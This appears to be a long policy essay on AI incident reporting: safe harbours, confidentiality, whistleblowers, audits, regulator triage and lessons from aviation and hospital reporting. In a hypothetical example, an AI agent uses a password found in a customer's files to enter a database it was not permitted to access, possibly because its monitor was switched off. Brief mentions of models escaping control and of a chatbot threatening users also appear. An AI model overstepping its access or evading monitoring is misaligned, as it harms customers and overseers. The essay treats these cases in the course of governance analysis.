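Better monitoring also has drawbacks. More sensitive monitors produce more alerts for staff to check. Detailed logs contain users' private conversations, and research has shown that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from data that a company has disguised.

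Legal reporting deadlines do little to encourage better monitoring. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly has fewer deadlines to meet. On the European Commission's reporting template, companies give both the date an incident began and the date they detected it. Officials could use these dates to calculate how long incidents go unnoticed at each company, and question those with the longest gaps.

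### Liability and safe harbours

A developer that knows about a flaw has to decide whether reporting it is worth the cost. Suppose lawsuits and lost customers will cost the developer $20 million if the flaw becomes known. If it reports the flaw, it loses the $20 million for certain. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the flaw comes to light anyway, and then it loses the same $20 million and pays a penalty for concealment.

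Suppose reporting a safety problem costs a company $20 million, while staying silent carries a one-in-ten chance of being found out and paying that $20 million plus a penalty. Silence is cheaper on average unless the penalty is more than $180 million. If a safe harbour (a legal promise not to use a good-faith report against the company, or to do so only in limited ways) reduces the cost of reporting to $5 million, any penalty above $30 million makes reporting cheaper.

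| Chance that a hidden flaw comes to light | Penalty needed without a safe harbour | Penalty needed with a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $180 million | $30 million |
| 20% | $80 million | $5 million |
| 50% | $20 million | None |

California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. In this example, a single fine of that size would never change the developer's decision. With a safe harbour and a 50% chance of discovery, the developer would report without any penalty, and in every other case $1 million is too little to make it report. Real developers could face several fines, or courts could hold them liable for hiding a danger, which Polinsky and Shavell mention as an issue in American lawsuits over medicines, medical devices, cars and tobacco. Still, the table suggests that raising the chance of discovery and lowering the cost of reporting can encourage disclosure more than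 a modest fine.

Kolt and colleagues propose that legislators create safe harbours for AI reporting, based on those in environmental and financial regulation. Aviation has a similar safe harbour, which gives limited immunity to pilots who report their own mistakes.

A safe harbour could protect careless developers. If the $15 million that the developer no longer pays in the example was compensation, the people harmed by the flaw bear that loss. A developer that can escape liability by reporting a flaw also has less reason to prevent it. It might release a model with weak safeguards, wait for problems to appear, and then report them promptly and candidly.

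Legislators can limit abuse of a safe harbour by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. Courts would not admit the report as evidence, but victims could still sue using other evidence of the company's negligence. The protection could also exclude deliberate violations and flaws that the company had already reported but not fixed. Each exception makes abuse harder, but also gives cautious company lawyers another reason to advise against reporting.

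Developers have reason to fear self-incrimination in Illinois, because the Attorney General will both receive incident reports and be able to sue the companies that send them. A developer that reports promptly and fully gives a potential opponent an account of its own failure, so it might describe the event as briefly as the law allows. Sending reports first to an agency with no power to prosecute would encourage candour, but the agency would need a rule for deciding which cases to pass on.

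### Confidentiality and dangerous details

A safe harbour can protect a company from lawsuits, but not from customers' reactions to what it reports. The usual remedies for this reputational risk are to keep reports confidential or remove the company's name. Both work by preventing outsiders from reacting to the company, which also stops them from putting pressure on it.

Suppose a developer confidentially reports the same broken safeguard three times in a year. The agency that receives the reports may press the company to fix it, or may do nothing because it is short of staff or reluctant to upset a large employer. Customers, journalists and voters can't tell which it did, so a confidential system relies heavily on the agency's diligence.

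Delayed publication would preserve more public scrutiny. An agency could keep a report secret while a flaw was dangerous, then publish the company's name, the date and the repair. The company would still be somewhat embarrassed, but it could point to the repair. The agency could also publish how many reports it had received and how often it had acted on them, giving the public some insight into its work without exposing any company.

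Anonymity gives developers little protection in an industry with so few companies, and removing enough detail to hide a company's identity may also remove what another developer needs to find the same flaw.

Trade secrets and dangerous details both call for limiting who receives a report. A developer loses money if a competitor learns how it trained its model, whereas other people may be hurt if a criminal learns how to bypass the model's safeguards. Developers have an incentive to describe trade secrets as dangerous details, because "too dangerous to publish" sounds better than "commercially sensitive". An agency that receives the full report can check which reason applies, but readers of a redacted public summary have to take the developer's word for it.

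Confidential channels can leak too. Kolt and colleagues warn that malicious actors could intercept reports or that intended recipients could misuse them. They want developers to protect reports in transit as carefully as sensitive information held internally. An agency that collected working jailbreaks and pathogen-related test results from every frontier developer would be a more attractive target than any single developer. The agency could reduce the danger by first asking for a description of the problem and having its experts examine the most dangerous material on the developer's premises instead of keeping a copy.

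### Silent rivals and the cost of reporting

The theory of unravelling predicts that silent companies will look worse than candid ones, but news coverage often has the opposite effect, as it did with the headlines about Anthropic's missing filters. Readers who thought no worse of competitors that had disclosed nothing made the same mistake as the players who were too trusting in the experiments by Jin and colleagues.

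A shared legal duty to report removes most of the disadvantage of being candid, but only among the companies it covers. A developer that operates in another jurisdiction, or whose model falls just below the computing threshold, can still gain by staying silent. The most careful of the covered companies may still look worst because they find more problems. Officials who compare companies by their number of reports should therefore also consider how much each company tested and monitored.

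Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may also lack the resources to collect, document and report the information their scheme requires, and suggest that government staff could help.

The largest companies will probably complain most about duplicate reporting. From 2027, if a developer loses control of a model and someone dies, it may have to notify five offices in three states and the EU, on different timetables. In the first days after such an event, the engineers who can explain what happened will also be needed to stop it happening again. One shared form would save them time without reducing the information any government receives.

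California's heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so cost is a weaker objection to them than it would be to extending the same duties to a university laboratory or a small company that adapts someone else's model.

### False and incomplete reports

A duty to report is of little use if companies can report whatever they like. Some errors will be unintentional. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that the European Commission's template asks for an incident's end date without defining it. One company might therefore give the date it repaired the system, and another the date the harm stopped. Forms could let companies mark a date as known, estimated or unknown.

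Deliberate omissions are harder to deal with. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which they expect would lead developers to set up internal procedures for accurate reporting. Covering negligence matters because a prosecutor might be unable to prove that managers intended to mislead, but could show that nobody checked the figures. If officials punished every mistake, however, companies would delay reporting until they were certain, or write reports too vague to be wrong. Early notices should therefore have to meet a lighter standard than final reports.

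Sanctions also depend on someone finding out what the company knew, and employees are often the only people who can say that a report left something out. Suppose a company omits a bad result, and each employee who knows about it has an independent 1% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does so is about 10% if ten employees know and 87% if 200 know. These figures are only illustrative, because real employees influence one another, but they show why Anthropic's practice of giving the full text of its risk reports to at least 200 employees makes an omission riskier.

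A company that wanted to avoid this could restrict its test results to a few people. That would make leaks less likely, but it would also keep the results from engineers who need them to make the model safer.

Employees will speak up more readily if the law protects them from losing their jobs. California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The narrowing matters because no one can predict who will see evidence of a problem. A contractor who labels data or an engineer who maintains the logs may notice that a filter is off before the safety team does.

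Even fully protected whistleblowers may not know enough to tell whether a company is hiding a risk. An employee may see an alarming test result without knowing about the safeguard that makes it harmless, or may not know that a report omits something because she has never read it. Whistleblowers make concealment risky, but their absence doesn't show that a company is telling the truth.

### Checking what companies report

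The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the lack of verification one of the main reasons SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal law. The group expects the state to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases unless outsiders check what companies report. It also quotes an expert report commissioned by Governor Newsom, which concluded that transparency alone is insufficient and pointed to how tobacco companies had distorted public understanding of the evidence.

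The group also complains that verification would not be enough, because SB 53 sets no minimum standard. A company could state that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, and an auditor could confirm that the statement was accurate. A company that promised more could later drop the promise by publishing a new policy, though the law requires it to explain the change. SB 53 also doesn't require companies to reduce serious risks they find in released models.

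Supporters of SB 53 can reply that a company that openly promised nothing would alarm its customers and invite stricter laws. That would require enough readers to notice what is missing, and the experiments give reason to doubt that they will.

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028. An auditor can fairly easily confirm that a company ran a test by inspecting the records or repeating the test. Confirming that the test was good enough takes expertise that few people outside the developers have. The hardest task is confirming that the company has no other, worse results, and Polinsky and Shavell assume that private auditors can't do it. Auditors need access to raw logs and permission to interview staff, because the company chooses what goes into any file it prepares.

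If a developer selects and pays its auditor, the auditor also has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it next year's contract. Because there are so few frontier developers, losing one client could mean losing a large part of its business. METR publicly rejected one of Anthropic's conclusions, which shows that an invited reviewer can still be critical. But Anthropic had chosen to invite METR, and a developer with more to hide could choose someone else.

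Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators approve the auditors, which would exclude the least competent firms but leave developers free to pick the most lenient of the rest. A regulator could instead assign an auditor to each developer and pay the auditors from a fee charged to all developers. Auditors would then have to satisfy the regulator to keep their work. They would still need the developer's cooperation, because only its staff know the model well, so the regulator would also need the power to penalise developers that withheld access.

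## How regulators turn reports into targeted rules

An auditor can confirm that a report is accurate, but officials still have to work out what it means and how to respond. Suppose a developer tells a state regulator that one of its AI agents, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, found a password in a customer's files and used it to open a database it had no permission to enter. The agent changed nothing, and nobody was harmed. Turning this report into a good rule takes several steps, and any of them can go wrong.

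### From receipt to response

After recording the report, officials have to triage it by deciding how urgent it is and who must see it. The harm done so far is a poor guide to urgency, because worse may follow. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives three conditions that together justify raising the alarm before anyone has confirmed harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. A case where a model has given a customer workable help with a weapon could meet all three, since the developer sees the conversation but not what the customer does next. The password report is less urgent, though another agent could soon do the same thing.

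California has not settled how it will sort the reports it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how to implement SB 53, lists triage among the choices the state must make early.

An investigator then has to find out why the agent used the password. Its training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks by any route. An engineer may have widened its permissions the week before, or someone may have switched off the monitor that should have stopped it. Each cause calls for a different remedy. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, investigators need technical records, such as what the agent did and how its tasks or permissions had changed, and organisational records, such as design changes after release and who approved them. These don't fit on California's short incident form, so the agency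 would have to ask the developer for them. The answers are even harder to check if the agent was working inside the developer's own company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that outsiders can hardly confirm a report on internal use without access to the models and the systems around them.

The investigator then compares the report with older ones. Suppose she finds three, from two other developers, in which agents also read stored passwords. The behaviour now looks like a common flaw in how companies build these products, rather than an oddity of one agent. She can find those reports only if the agency files them by cause. Some classifications instead sort incidents by the harm they did, which makes a near miss that harmed nobody easy to lose. The AI Incident Database hosts classifications of both kinds, but nobody has applied any of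 them to the whole database.

Officials can then choose among several responses. A warning to other developers takes days and isn't binding, so a single well-documented report may justify it. An inspection shows whether a particular company has the same weakness. A technical standard describes a safe practice, such as a secure way to store passwords, and a rule makes it compulsory. Since a rule costs companies the most and is the hardest to withdraw, officials should normally have several reports with a common cause before writing one.

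Regulators may not need a new rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points out that existing regulators may already have the power to deal with risks that an incident-reporting system uncovers. If the database in the example held medical records, a privacy regulator might be able to act at once.

A US regulator's warning about a pattern of incidents with driverless cars was recently followed by a state law. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, for instance by blocking ambulances. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that California's governor signed SB 1246 on 30 September. The law provides for local technicians who attend incidents,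 notice to local governments when a whole system fails, and penalties for blocking emergency operations.

Much of that law addresses the failures the regulator had described, but most of it takes effect only in July 2028, two years after the letter. AI agents could change a great deal in that time. Driverless cars are also an easier case, because firefighters can see a car blocking their fire engine and complain about it. But the evidence that an agent misused a password may be only in the logs of the companies involved.

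### What better aim is worth

Suppose ten developers sell agents like the one in the example, and three of them leave passwords where agents can read them. Suppose also that a rule on password storage would cost each developer it covers $2 million, and would prevent $5 million of harm at each of those three developers and none at the other seven.

A rule for all ten companies costs $20 million and prevents $15 million of harm, a net loss of $5 million, so having no rule would be better. A rule for only the three costs $6 million and prevents the same harm, a net gain of $9 million. To find out which three, the regulator makes all ten report how they store passwords. Reporting costs $0.5 million per company, or $5 million in total, which reduces the net gain to $4 million. If one of the three leaves the practice out of its report, the rule covers only two. It then prevents $10 million of harm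 and costs $4 million, and after the $5 million spent on reporting, the net gain is $1 million. The company that hid the practice also saves the $2 million that each of the other two has to spend.

Legislators normally write rules that apply to a practice rather than to named companies. They can use reports to identify which practice to regulate, and inspectors can use the same reports to decide where to look for it.

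The balance changes when the harm is much greater.

| Who has to follow the rule | Net gain if each hazard would cause $5 million of harm | Net gain if each would cause $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| All ten, with no reporting | −$5 million | $130 million |
| The three, identified from reports | $4 million | $139 million |
| Two of the three; the third hides its practice | $1 million | $91 million |
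| The five largest, two of them hazardous, with no reporting | 0 | $90 million |

With $50 million at stake each time, a rule that covers every developer does almost as well as a perfectly targeted one, and $39 million better than a targeted rule that misses one hazardous developer. Accurate targeting is therefore most valuable when a rule is expensive compared with the harm it prevents. If the hazard could cause a catastrophe and the regulator doubts the reports, it has good reason to cover everyone. This limits what Kolt and colleagues can claim for reporting, because narrow rules are riskiest for the hazards that worry them most.

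The last row of the table shows a regulator that uses company size in place of information about practices. The American state laws similarly use thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, which officials can check without knowing what a model does. Such a threshold works better the more closely it matches the risk. One that covered four developers, including all three hazardous ones, would gain $7 million in the first column, which is more than reporting would gain, because nobody has to pay for reports.

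A regulator can also use a threshold to decide which developers must report, then use their reports to decide which of them must change. If six developers met the threshold, including the three hazardous ones, the gain would be $6 million. SB 53 sets a threshold for reporting but does not use the reports to decide who must change.

A mistake in a threshold does little harm when the threshold only determines who must report. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what they can do with their systems. They accept that computing power and cost can be poor guides to risk. But if a threshold wrongly brings a company into a registration scheme, the company does some unnecessary paperwork, which they consider negligible compared with the risks.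 They want regulators to weigh costs and benefits carefully before using a threshold to determine who may deploy a model, though they add that thresholds may be the only workable guide until agencies can evaluate risks well themselves.

Using a threshold to decide who reports creates a blind spot. If most companies above the threshold turn out to be harmless, the regulator will learn from their reports that the threshold is too low. But companies below it don't report, so the regulator won't learn from them if the threshold is too high. In California, the computing threshold causes this problem more than the revenue threshold does, because smaller companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations still have to report incidents. Tips from the public and tests by outside researchers could provide some of the missing information.

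Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as change its value. Good analysis of what caused the reported problems would help them choose the replacement. If most of the serious reports involved agents with access to outside systems, regardless of how much computing power had gone into the model, such access would be a better test than computing power of who needs a strict rule.

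### Why a count of reports misleads

Report counts alone can mislead an official about where the danger is greatest, because they also depend on how much each company's agents work and what share of incidents its monitoring catches. Suppose company A files 40 incident reports in a year and company B files 10 (again, invented figures). A's agents worked for 80 million hours and B's for 5 million, so A had 0.5 reports per million hours and B had 2. If A's monitoring catches 80% of its incidents and B's catches 20%, each company had 50 incidents, or about 0.6 per million hours for A and 10 for B. B's incident rate is therefore sixteen times A's, although B filed a quarter as many reports.

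*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* identifies three factors that determine an uncorrected count of incidents: how often harm occurs for a given amount of use, how much people use the system, and how likely anyone is to notice and report an incident. A rising count may reflect a change in any of them.

For driverless cars, officials can separate the first two. Companies that test them on California's roads have to report collisions, and state records show how many miles the cars drove autonomously. The study used these records as a check on 75 incidents that the AI Incident Database had gathered from the media between 2014 and 2025. Incidents were reported after an average delay of 170 days, so a fall in the latest figures may only mean that some reports haven't arrived yet. For deepfakes, the study had to estimate use from the popularity of eight software projects on the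 code-sharing site GitHub, which is a much weaker guide.

AI agents have no obvious unit of use equivalent to a mile. Hours of work or the number of actions an agent takes in outside systems might serve. California's incident form has no questions about use, so unless Cal OES gets usage figures elsewhere, its yearly summary will contain incident counts but no rates.

Unclear and inconsistent definitions also make incident counts hard to compare. If 500 customers use the same trick to get past a safeguard, a developer could report one incident or 500, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists this as an unsettled question. A company that files each case separately would seem to have 500 times as many incidents as one that files them together. Officials can't add California's "critical safety incidents" to Europe's "serious incidents" either, because the two terms cover different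 events.

The public-health study suggests that officials judge which of six phases a type of incident has reached, rather than treat incident counts as measurements. First there is no evidence of incidents, then they are rare, and then they expand rapidly, growing faster than use. The problem then becomes persistent and uncontrolled, then persistent but controlled, and finally rare again. The suggested response differs by phase, ranging from watching for early signs to compulsory reporting, audits and sustained enforcement.

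The researchers found that statistical models alone could not determine the phase, and they recommend panels of experts who use the models as one aid among several. The press can spread such judgements widely. When the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model", the *Guardian* reported it four days later as the finding of a study. An agency that declares a hazard out of control will probably attract even more attention, so it should publish its reasons with its verdict.

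### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) borrows a practice from cybersecurity for capabilities that nobody has yet misused. A researcher who finds a software flaw often reports it privately first, so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. The paper proposes the same head start for "dual-use" capabilities, which people could use to attack or to defend.

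The proposed reporting system has three roles. Finders discover a dangerous AI capability and may be developers, hired testers, independent researchers or government evaluators. A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, receives their reports, triages them and passes the important ones to defenders. Defenders, who can reduce the danger, include government agencies, AI companies, firms that rent out computing power and companies that make DNA to order.

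In one imagined scenario, a developer discovers partway through a training run that its model has become far better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who alerts the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency verifies the result and escalates it to the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Over the following months, officials and the developer use the model to find weaknesses in power, water and other networks so the operators can repair them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves little with it.

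The scenario shows that a report about an AI model can lead to action beyond the company that built it. If a model makes it easier to design a pathogen, officials might ask DNA manufacturers to screen their orders more strictly. They could also require tests of other models trained at a similar scale to see whether the danger is confined to one company.

All of this takes time, and according to O'Brien and colleagues, defenders have a head start only if malicious actors either don't know that the capability exists or have no access to a model that has it. A developer gives up the second protection if it publishes its model weights or lets a thief copy them. The scenario illustrates the idea but doesn't test it, because it assumes that every official does the right thing and that the rival takes a full year to catch up.

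O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and found gaps at every stage. Tests of dangerous capabilities were not reliable enough. Companies feared that the government would leak their secrets, and a tester who got a model to produce classified nuclear information might break the law by passing it on. Agencies had clear responsibility for biological and cyber threats, but it was unclear who should handle the risk of a model that deceives people or acts on its own.

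The experts agreed most strongly that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report too much because they fear being punished for not reporting, or too little because they are unsure whether a safe harbour covers them.

Unlike this design, California's system does not assign defenders to particular threats. Cal OES receives incident reports and can pass them to other agencies, but SB 53 does not specify which agency must deal with a model that helps with pathogens and which with a model that escapes control.

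### Who could do this work

The existing bodies each have some of the qualities that Kolt and colleagues ask of a recipient: security, competence, authority and independence.

Cal OES runs its portal through the state's cybersecurity centre, whose staff probably have experience with confidential warnings. Cal OES does not state on its page about the law how many people read the reports or what they know about AI. At least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie study, now works at Cal OES. The agency competes for such specialists with the companies it has to watch. Another of the study's writers has moved to Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

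The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security received the reports that the 2023 executive order required. O'Brien and colleagues doubted that the Bureau could share them with other agencies on the scale needed. The reporting requirement also relied on a legal power that the government had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry, which left it open to challenge in court. O'Brien and colleagues asked Congress to fund the body then called the US AI Safety Institute, so that officials could test models themselves or take part in companies' tests.

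Britain's AI Security Institute exists mainly to do the technical side of this work. It develops and runs tests of advanced models, and has released its testing software for others to use. But few British rules would result in reports to the institute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 44 British provisions on the AI governance topics it studied, only two of which concerned serious incidents. The institute therefore depends largely on what developers choose to show it.

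On paper, the EU AI Office is the best placed of these bodies, because it receives both incident reports and detailed reports on new models, and the European Commission can impose large fines. The work also suits it. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and reviewing the model reports takes that kind of judgement. So besides legal powers, the office needs people who can spot a test that was too easy or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results.

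*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

A California bureau that investigates possible crimes behind serious workplace accidents shows what can happen when duties grow faster than staff. Each year, 2,300 to 2,800 cases fall within its remit. According to National Law Review's *Understanding California AB 2321, Part 3*, the bureau filled nine posts in 2024 and is getting 14 more, but says it can investigate only some of these cases. A new law will still widen its duties in January 2027. An AI office should have fewer reports to read, because there are far fewer frontier developers than workplaces,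 but each report could take much longer to investigate. If legislators extend reporting to near misses without paying for more investigators, they will mostly add to the backlog.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

Many people who debate AI rules agree that governments need more information, but they disagree about whether governments should wait for it before adopting strict rules.

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and insisted that California's approach rest on empirical evidence. He then asked for a report, which Bommasani and colleagues delivered in June 2025. They recommend "trust but verify", in which developers disclose how they manage risk and independent parties check their claims. These disclosures would help officials judge whether developers' precautions are enough or whether the law should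 require more. They would also help an agency with few inspectors decide which companies to inspect. Bommasani and colleagues want independent checks as well, partly because developers cannot disclose what they have failed to discover about their own models.

The Carnegie study of November 2026 builds on this. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. In their view, SB 53 eases the dilemma because it produces evidence for later rules. Some of the same people worked on both this study and the earlier report, including Singer, a lead writer of both, so the study does not independently confirm the report.

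SB 53 relied much more on trust than on verification. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws on verification that California added in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence.

Casper and colleagues distrust calls for more evidence when people use them to justify delay. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades calling for more research before anyone acted. Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to reveal and researchers study what is easy to measure. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. A good record can also mislead, as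 it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful flights before the one that destroyed it.

One of their targets is a 2024 article arguing that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching measures. Bommasani was its first author, and several others who worked on the California report signed it. The report takes a broader view of evidence, which includes simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which people deliberately attack a model, as well as harm that has already occurred.

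The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests. Casper and colleagues concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason not to postpone process regulation, which produces the missing understanding. Their 15 proposals include model registration, risk assessments, reports on security and computing power, and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

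People still disagree about how to treat a catastrophe that has never happened. Reports can't show a pattern of such events, and the first report of one may come too late. The example of the ten developers favours acting early, since a broad rule wastes little compared with what it might prevent. But that holds only if officials know the rule would work. If they don't know which safeguard stops a model from escaping control, they may impose a useless one on everybody. That is a good argument for waiting, but only if someone is gathering the missing information in the meantime. Legislators could also decide beforehand how much evidence would be enough, for example by making outside testing compulsory once two developers have reported the same dangerous capability.

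California has returned to some of the measures its governor rejected. After the agent break-ins of 2026, his administration published recommendations on 18 November that the state set minimum safety standards. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations would also widen incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order an emergency shutdown. People who wanted to gather evidence first can argue that the evidence persuaded a sceptical governor, but critics can reply that this took more than two years, during which companies built much more powerful models.

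Some supporters of SB 53 never wanted it to lead to stricter rules. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for requiring disclosure rather than imposing technical requirements or approval before release. Companies may fear that their own reports will be used to justify tougher regulation, and Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen. They reply that policymakers would then have been persuaded by evidence, as they should be. This reply may satisfy voters more than the company lawyers who decide how much to report.

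Other opponents object to the cost. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that SB 53 makes developers spend time and money on "hypothetical risks", as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reported. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz feared that the law could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies. Casper and colleagues respond that major developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on their list. This is a reasonable answer for those developers but not for smaller ones. Cost does matter, because raising the cost of each report in the example of the ten developers from $0.5 million to $1 million would turn the $4 million gain into a $1 million loss.

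Some also fear that each state will write its own rules. Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Senator Ted Cruz has called such a patchwork "cataclysmic". California, New York and Illinois so far share one definition of an incident, but their definitions could diverge if California widens its own and the other two keep theirs. A developer would then have to judge the same event by two standards, and officials in the three states could no longer add up their reports.

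## What reporting achieved in aviation, medicine and environmental protection

Many proposals for AI reporting rest on a comparison with older industries, but the evidence from those industries is mixed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* credits systematic incident monitoring with improving safety in aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, want to adapt such systems to AI. Aviation has the most admired system, but it is hard to tell how many crashes it prevented. American hospitals routinely file incident reports, but few lead to changes. One of the clearest measured improvements came from a much less famous rule that required water suppliers to write to their customers.

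### A hazard that one airline already knew about

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was on its way to Washington when strong crosswinds forced it to divert to Dulles airport. The aircraft was at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles from the airport when a controller told the crew they were cleared for the approach. The pilots thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet straight away. The captain noticed a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet on his chart, but decided the clearance allowed him to go lower. The controller considered the pilots responsible for staying clear of the hills. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

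Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported the incident through an anonymous programme that United had recently started for its staff, and United warned its other pilots. *Partners and Programs* (Jackman, 2016) recounts that there was no way to share that warning with TWA and other airlines.

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had also received warnings, though people usually describe this case as a failure to pass on information. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), someone notified the FAA of United's near miss. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, found in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers understood some terms differently.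 The US Air Force and TWA had pointed out that pilots could misinterpret this clearance.

FAA officials told the investigators that they had not known of any potential misunderstanding. The NTSB concluded that the evidence did not support this claim, and listed the FAA's failure to act in time as a contributing factor in the crash. A better reporting system could have brought United's warning to TWA's pilots, but it could not have made the FAA act on a problem it already knew about.

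### NASA as a neutral recipient

In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme for the whole industry. Pilots had reason to distrust it because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to collect and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying for it and NASA running it.

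A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove the details that would identify the reporter and add the report to a database. If the hazard is still there, they can alert people who can remove it. In or shortly before 1996, NASA issued alerts about confusing taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana and a gyroscope failure in the autopilot of a Boeing 747.

The immunity is a limited safe harbour of the kind discussed earlier. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days, but the FAA may still record the violation. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

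In its first 20 years, the system handled more than 338,000 reports and issued more than 2,500 alerts, or about one for every 135 reports. NASA says it never broke a reporter's confidentiality in that time. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which compares reporting systems in nine American industries, states that the total had passed two million reports by 2023.

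Some groups use the system much more than others. Of the 2,568 reports that NASA received in March 1996, airline pilots sent 1,815 and air traffic controllers sent 83. Pilots outnumber controllers and may also value the immunity more. At the time, NASA was trying to get more reports from maintenance staff and flight attendants, who see hazards that pilots don't.

### Why nobody can say how many crashes it prevented

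NASA wrote in 1996 that the system had "without any doubt" saved lives. That is plausible, since an airport that fixes a confusing sign removes a hazard. But NASA was assessing its own programme and did not estimate how many lives it had saved. The number of alerts doesn't show how many recipients acted on them, and NASA cannot order airlines or airports to do so.

Researchers usually measure a programme's effect by comparing organisations that have it with similar ones that don't. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened to the whole American aviation industry at once, so there was no comparison group. The number of reports isn't a reliable measure either, since it may rise only because pilots trust NASA more.

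Many other things changed at the same time. After the TWA crash, the NTSB made 14 recommendations and called for pilots and controllers to use the same definitions. The FAA moved to add a warning to controllers' radar for aircraft at the wrong altitude. The pilots' association AOPA credits today's much greater safety to clearer communication with controllers and to equipment that warns pilots when they are close to the ground. Both changes followed from crash investigations, which the country would have carried out even without a confidential reporting system.

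Wei and Heim conclude that the FAA's voluntary programmes have helped the industry learn, and that ASRS has uncovered hazards that no other source revealed. This is good evidence that people learned something useful, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in crashes was due to that learning.

### Harm that hospital staff did not report

Medicine allows a better test, because investigators can count harm to patients without relying on reports. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, did this for a nationally representative sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. It found that 27% had suffered some harm from their care, and that the harm was serious for half of these patients. It then asked the hospitals for their incident reports on the same events.

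All 189 hospitals surveyed had a reporting system, but these systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients, according to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Staff did not consider another 62% of events reportable. The remaining 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. HealthExec's *OIG*, a trade-press account of the study, adds that staff reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient, so even the most serious harm often went unreported.

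Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff reported, and changed a policy after five. Overall, for every 100 patients harmed, staff reported about 14 cases, and hospitals investigated about ten and changed a policy after about two.

The last two figures are rough because they rest on only 40 reports. The sample also included harm that good care could not have prevented, so a hospital sometimes had no policy to change. Even so, most cases never got past the first step because they were not reported. Administrators knew their systems missed many cases but kept relying on them because they valued the staff's own accounts.

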